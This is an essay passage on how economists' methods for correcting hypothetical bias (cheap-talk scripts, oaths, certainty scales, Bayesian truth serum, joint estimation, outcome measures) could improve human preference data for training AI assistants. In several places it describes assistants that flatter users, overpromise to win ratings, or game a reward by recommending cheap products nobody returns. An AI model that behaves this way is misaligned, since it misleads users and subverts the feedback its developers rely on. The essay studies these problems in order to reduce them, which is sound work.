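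## Can better questions or combined data close the gap?

Raters may vote for an answer because it is pleasant, and users may keep sending messages because they are lonely, so neither votes nor usage is a safe guide to what helps users. Economists have a similar problem with surveys and purchases, and they have tried two solutions. They change the question so that people's answers come closer to what they would actually choose, or they fit one model to both stated and actual choices so that each can be used to correct errors in the other.

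It is hard to tell whether a better question has worked. Haghani and colleagues found 56 tests of ways to reduce hypothetical bias in choice experiments. In about half, researchers compared the improved survey with real or more realistic choices. In the rest, they compared it only with an ordinary survey and usually took lower willingness to pay as a sign of success, because people tend to overstate what they would pay. Studies of giving people time to think show why this is risky. In three studies with no real choices to compare against, researchers counted the method as a success, including one in which a night's reflection cut average willingness to pay by about 40%. The one study with a real benchmark concerned cash payments to improve public hygiene in South Africa. People who had time to think said they would accept less money than people who answered at once. Both groups named less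 than it actually took to get people to join, so the extra time made the answers less accurate.

### Warnings, oaths and stakes

Before people answer, a cheap-talk script describes hypothetical bias, suggests why it happens and asks them to choose as they would in real life. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, tallied eight estimates of the script's effect. The bias disappeared in three, shrank in three and did not change in one. In the other, the script pushed people's answers below what others really paid.

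Researchers could easily write such a script for raters, warning them that people tend to reward length and agreement, but nobody appears to have published a test of one. Two findings suggest that it would work less well for raters than in a short survey, because many raters do difficult work for hours. In a study of food choices, the script helped only people who found the task easy, and in a study of environmental policy, its effect faded as people made more choices. Raters might also overcorrect. In an experiment on buying a tree, people who had read the script were more sensitive to price than people spending real money. Similarly, a rater warned about length might mark down an answer that needs to be long.

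Other researchers ask people to sign an oath, which in one version includes the words "I will tell the truth and always provide honest answers". Loomis describes two experiments in which oaths reduced or removed the bias. There is less evidence from choice experiments. Of the five that Haghani and colleagues list, two found lower willingness to pay under oath and three found no significant change, and none had real choices to compare with the answers. There seems to be no published test with people who rate AI responses. An oath might help a rater who would otherwise change an honest label under pressure from a colleague, as one of Google's raters described, but it can't help one who sincerely mistakes confidence for accuracy.

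A consequentiality script tells people that their answers may influence a real decision. In an experiment on a tree-planting project, survey answers matched binding choices only among people who thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy. But the answers of people who believe this do not always predict real votes better. Before a vote on open space and historic preservation in Massachusetts, 50.7% of all survey respondents said they would vote yes, compared with 57.4% of those who thought the survey was consequential. In the actual vote, 53.5% voted yes, which was slightly closer to the figure for the whole sample.

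*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they knew they were training an AI system. Some participants overrode their own judgment to teach the system norms they wanted it to have. A rater who enjoys a rude joke might therefore vote for a polite one instead. This helps if the developer wants to know how people think an assistant should behave, but not if the developer wants to know what people like.

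Raters could also be given a material stake, as in choice experiments where one of each participant's choices becomes binding. A rater could compare 20 pairs of recipes, knowing they will have to cook and eat one of their picks, drawn at random. This would work for recipes, exercise plans and study guides, but not for advice on chemotherapy. No study of people rating AI responses appears to have tried it.

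### How sure are you?

After someone says they would buy something or donate, a researcher can ask how sure they are, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and count the unsure yeses as noes. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would donate, and 48 of them rate their certainty at 5 or higher, 35 at 7 or higher and 20 at 9 or higher. The researcher could then predict 48, 35 or 20 donors, depending on the cutoff.

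Adjusting for respondents' certainty has the best record in Loomis's review. It removed the bias in six of ten estimates, reduced it in two and overcorrected in two. In a study of land damaged by wildfire, hypothetical willingness to pay was three times the real figure, and the adjustment removed most of the gap. Hypothetical answers have matched real donations reasonably well with a certainty cutoff of about 7, but a researcher who has no real donations to compare with can't be sure which cutoff to use.

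The method also assumes that only yeses can be wrong. It changes yeses to noes but never the reverse, so it would increase the error where people understate what they would pay. Loomis cites a survey of deer and elk hunters whose stated willingness to pay for a licence was about half of what their purchases implied, perhaps because they feared that a high answer would raise the fee.

A comparison of two answers has no equivalent of "no", so a developer can treat an unsure vote for answer A as a tie but has no reason to turn it into a vote for B. If 60 raters choose a flattering answer and 40 choose a candid one, and half of each group are unsure, dropping the unsure votes leaves 30 against 20, which is still a 60% majority. Filtering by certainty removes noise, but it removes a bias only if the biased raters are less sure than the others.

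The closest tests in AI have used a model's confidence rather than a person's. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), researchers trained a larger model on a small language model's labels for pairs of answers. On harmlessness, the larger model scored 72.3% when trained on only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about, 67.4% when trained on all of them, and 66.2% when trained on human labels. These scores are for gold reward accuracy, which measures agreement with a reward model, so the improvement may not benefit users.

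A simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also seems to support filtering, although its setup differs from filtering. The reward model performed worse as the researchers made more comparisons ambiguous, giving each answer a 40–60% chance of winning. They did this by turning clear comparisons into ambiguous ones, whereas a developer who drops ambiguous pairs ends up with a smaller dataset and no additional clear pairs.

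Many human raters already label their preferences as slight or clear. These labels mix up how much better an answer is with how certain the rater is, because a rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better without being able to check. A separate question about certainty would distinguish the two.

### What would other people choose?

People who want to look generous have less reason to exaggerate when the question is about somebody else. In two laboratory experiments that Loomis cites, asking people what others would pay removed the bias. In a Swedish-led experiment on donations to environmental projects, this approach reduced the gap between hypothetical and real choices, but the gap remained large.

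Raters already judge on behalf of others, so asking them to do so would add little in ordinary rating work. It may be more useful to ask this of users, who judge replies for themselves. Someone who has just read a reply that takes their side in a quarrel could be asked, "Which of these replies would be better for a friend in your position?" The question might reduce the influence of flattery while leaving the judgment to the person who knows the situation best. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

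The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, also asks about other people, but uses the answers to decide whom to reward. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give it. The main part of the score is

ln(actual share who gave your answer ÷ share the group predicted)

and a second part rewards accurate predictions. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people expected, even if it is a minority view. This works because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Someone who holds an opinion thus has reason to expect that the group will underestimate it.

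In the earlier example of the wrong dose, suppose the group predicts that 30% of raters will choose the correct answer over the more polished one, and 40% do. Raters who chose the correct answer each score ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29, while those who chose the polished one score ln(0.60/0.70) = −0.15. A rater who spotted the error therefore gains by choosing the correct answer, whereas a bonus for matching colleagues would favor the polished one.

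Results with people are mixed. In one study the method removed hypothetical bias for only one of the goods tested, while in another it did better than an oath. The guarantees also don't fit rating work exactly. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses a related method to evaluate and train language models, calls the usual assumption that everyone starts with the same beliefs unrealistic. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) note that most such schemes make honesty the best policy only on average. That is enough if a rater's pay rises in step with the score, but if only the top tenth get a bonus, a rater may do better by gambling on unusual answers. Zhang and colleagues designed a scheme for two-way judgments in which honesty gives a better chance of reaching any given score.

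Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, also used the truth serum to train a language model, without human judgments or correct answers. The model answered the same true-or-false question many times while a user pressed a view on it. Each response also predicted how the others would answer, and the truth-serum score served as the reward. After training, the rate at which the model changed its answer under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

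So developers can reduce one kind of sycophancy without improving the questions they ask raters. But the method elicits the model's existing beliefs, so it helps only where those beliefs are mostly right. It doesn't help determine whether a user wants a blunt answer or a gentle one. Similarly, a truth serum for human raters can only elicit their sincere opinions. If most raters sincerely think the flattering answer is better, they will say so and be rewarded for it.

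### Teaching raters what to look for

A developer can also tell raters which criterion to use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a game in which a delivery vehicle moves across a grid. Each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Participants learned these rules and then compared short stretches of driving. They could judge them by at least two criteria:

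- **Points so far.** The better stretch is the one that collects more points.
- **Quality of decisions.** The better stretch is the one that falls less far short of the best possible play. A vehicle that heads for the goal beats one that wanders off to pick up a coin.

The researchers taught one group of ten people to calculate the first measure and another group of ten to calculate the second. After practice with feedback, each person compared 50 pairs. Each group followed the measure it had learned significantly more closely than people without this training did.

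Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to promote a third criterion instead moved people significantly towards judging the quality of decisions. Developers should therefore test the wording of their guidelines before relying on it.

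Following the criterion did not guarantee a better result. A reward model trained on the choices of people who had learned to count points led to worse play than one trained on the choices of people without this training. The researchers attribute this to the criterion, because many different sets of rules can explain choices made that way. The training also carried over only partly to a new game with different rules. People who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned the harder criterion followed it no more closely than the control group. The researchers suspect this group was tired.

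The groups were small and the game was simple, but the larger obstacle to using this with assistants is that everyone in the game knew what a coin was worth. A developer can teach raters to ask "Would this user make a better decision?", but can't tell them how much a piece of advice about a café is worth.

### Judging after the outcome

Instead of asking raters to predict what an answer will lead to, a developer can show them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with simulated outcomes. In their main example, a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution asks a shopping assistant about three models. The assistant can see their features but the customer can't. Training then goes as follows:

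1. A language model playing the customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy.
2. The same model simulates what happens next, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
3. It then compares two such episodes, knowing how each turned out, and says which assistant gave the better service.

In ordinary RLHF, the judge has to predict the outcome at the end of the conversation, and the assistant can raise that prediction by overpromising. Here the simulated outcome does not depend on what the assistant claimed, so a false claim about 8K resolution does not increase its reward. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even when the simulation is imperfect.

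They then tested two trained assistants on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, talked to one assistant and rated it twice, before and after learning whether the product met the requirement. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who spent $500 when a $400 option would have been enough scored 0.8.

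| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had collected only the immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between an assistant that helped people and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Among people who used the helpful assistant, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

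The people in this experiment only tested the assistants, and a language model made all the training judgments. They also had no money at stake and no real need for an 8K television. Most importantly, the outcome could be looked up in a table. Simulating a year of trade at a café would be much harder, and errors in the simulation would matter more. A simulator that predicted success for most cafés would make encouragement look like good advice, even if the assistant could not influence the simulation. On a general test of sycophancy, the method lowered the rate only slightly, from 68.5% to 66.7%.

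A delayed survey replaces the simulation with real events by asking the user, a month after the conversation, whether the advice worked. The main difficulty is that unhappy users may have left. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users had a bad outcome, and 10% of them reply, compared with 30% of everyone else. The developer gets 10 complaints among 280 replies and concludes that 3.6% of users had a bad outcome, when the true figure is 10%. Paying people to reply would help, as would asking about facts, such as whether they returned the television. Waiting can't fix every judgment, though. The developers in METR's study misjudged how much time AI had saved them even after finishing the work, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it.

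### One model for two kinds of choice

In a survey, a researcher can vary the length of the answers being compared without changing their accuracy, but the choice has no consequences for respondents. In real use the choice matters, but longer answers may also be more accurate, so it is hard to tell whether users are responding to length or accuracy. Transport economists have combined survey and behavioural data since at least 1990.

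For an assistant, joint estimation would use raters' choices from a designed survey and users' choices between answers in ordinary use. Both share one set of feature weights, w:

P(rater prefers A) = σ(λ₁ × w·(x_A − x_B) + c₁)

P(user chooses A) = σ(λ₂ × w·(x_A − x_B) + c₂)

Here x lists an answer's features, such as accuracy and length, and w·(x_A − x_B) adds up the weighted differences between the two answers. The scales λ₁ and λ₂ allow one group to choose more noisily than the other, and analysts set one of them to 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ account for any bias specific to one setting, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes a similar idea for raters alone, with a separate scale for each rater, from 0 for random labels to 1 for ideal ones.

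A likelihood-ratio test checks whether one set of weights really fits both sources. The analyst fits the two datasets separately, then together, and calculates

2 × (log-likelihood of the separate models − log-likelihood of the joint model)

Suppose the separate models have log-likelihoods of −620 and −1,340, which add up to −1,960, and the joint model has −1,963. The statistic is twice the difference, or 6. With two features, the joint model has one fewer parameter than the separate models combined, so a statistic above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the weights were the same. The analyst would conclude that raters and users weigh the features differently.

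Economists have had good results with joint estimation. Researchers judged it effective in all 11 studies listed by Haghani and colleagues. In one of these, on smoking, using real choices to correct the scale and constants substantially changed the forecasts. But some of this success comes from how the method was tested. In an early study of commuters, the joint model was considered an improvement because it was more consistent with a model of real choices than the survey alone was, but the joint model had been fitted partly to those same choices.

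Another way to combine the sources is to build the survey around something the person has already done. In a study of commuters, an ordinary survey understated the value they placed on their time. When researchers instead took each person's actual trip and hypothetically made it worse, or made the alternatives better, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the value implied by real trips. A developer could take an answer that a user accepted last week, shorten it by half and ask which version the user would rather have had. That would keep the user's own question and experience while letting the developer vary one feature at a time.

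### When both sources share a bias

Joint estimation can detect a bias only if the bias affects the two sources differently. Suppose accuracy is worth 1.0 per unit to users and flattery is worth nothing, but flattery influences the choices of both raters and users.

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on flattery | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 |
| Users' choices | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 to 1 |
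| Actual value to users | 1.0 | 0 | Flattery has no value |

The users' weights are exactly 0.4 times the raters' weights. The joint model treats this as a difference in noise, sets λ₂ to 0.4 and fits both datasets perfectly. Apart from random variation, the test statistic is zero, and collecting more data won't change that. If answer A has one more unit of accuracy and B has three more units of flattery, the model scores A relative to B at 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it ranks B higher even though B is worse for the user.

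The worry that surveys and behaviour share a bias is realistic. Raters in Anthropic's data favoured answers that matched users' beliefs, and people who discussed their own conflicts gave higher ratings to a model that took their side and were more willing to return to it. A developer who found that surveys and behaviour agreed about flattery might take this as confirmation that users value it, when both results reflected the same human weakness for flattery.

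A failed test is also hard to interpret. If users' weights were 0.4 and 0.4, the ratios would differ and the test would probably detect it. But the statistic would be the same whether users were more easily flattered than raters or raters were missing something about a warm tone that users have good reason to value.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a filter with a similar weakness. Users compare answers from two models, one known to be stronger. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often, while careless users should choose each about equally often. The method uses this difference to estimate how attentive each user is, then trains only on the attentive users' labels. This should remove a lot of random clicking. But if the stronger model is also more flattering, the method will classify users who enjoy flattery as attentive and may classify careful users who prefer plain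 answers as careless.

### Adding surveys to a ranking

Platforms that recommend posts face the same choice between signals on a larger scale. A platform can ask a small share of its users whether they want more posts like the one they just read. It can then train a model to predict everyone else's answers and add those predictions to the ranking. Suppose a ranking gives 1 point for a predicted like and 27 for a predicted reply, the ratio in the code Twitter published. The last column adds 3 points for a predicted "yes, show me more".

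| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a "yes" | Score without survey | Score with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Useful explanation | 20% | 1% | 70% | 0.47 | 2.57 |

The posts and percentages are invented, but evidence from real platforms supports the same conclusion, with limits. Milli and colleagues cite industry experts who thought such a ranking could keep more users. But survey answers have their own biases, and the feed in Milli's simulation contained less anger but about as many attacks on the reader's political opponents.

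Higher user retention is also a limited measure of success, because return visits are a form of engagement. They can show a company considering a survey-based ranking that the ranking doesn't drive users away, but not that users are better off for having stayed. Developers who added predicted survey answers to an assistant's reward, much as Meta added predicted hearts, would need a different kind of evidence to show that users were better off.

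### What an independent outcome adds

An outcome measure can detect a bias that two sources share, if the measure doesn't depend on what the user or rater thinks of the answer. Examples are whether a customer kept the television, whether the code still worked a month later, and how many hours a task took.

A developer could randomly assign users to two versions of a shopping assistant that are equally accurate but differ in how much they flatter. If raters and users both prefer the flattering version, but its users return just as many products, the weight of 0.5 on flattery reflects something other than better purchases, and the developer could reduce it. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a fall in returns from 30% to 25% would require about 1,250 purchases in each group, far fewer than the million or more prompts that each version of Meta's assistant answered in its test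 of hearts.

Economists have used a similar shortcut called CVM-X. Researchers ask a large group what they would pay for a good, invite some of them to a laboratory to buy it with real money, and use the ratio of real to hypothetical payments to correct all the survey answers. The method's inventors warned that a correction measured on goods people can take home may not apply to public goods. A correction for flattery measured on television purchases may likewise be wrong for advice about a marriage, where there is no product to return and some of the warmth may be what the user came for.

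An outcome also stops being an independent check once developers train on it. An assistant rewarded for fewer returns could learn to recommend only cheap products that nobody bothers to send back. A developer who trains on one outcome needs to keep another for checking the assistant, such as an inspector's judgment of whether the product met the customer's needs.
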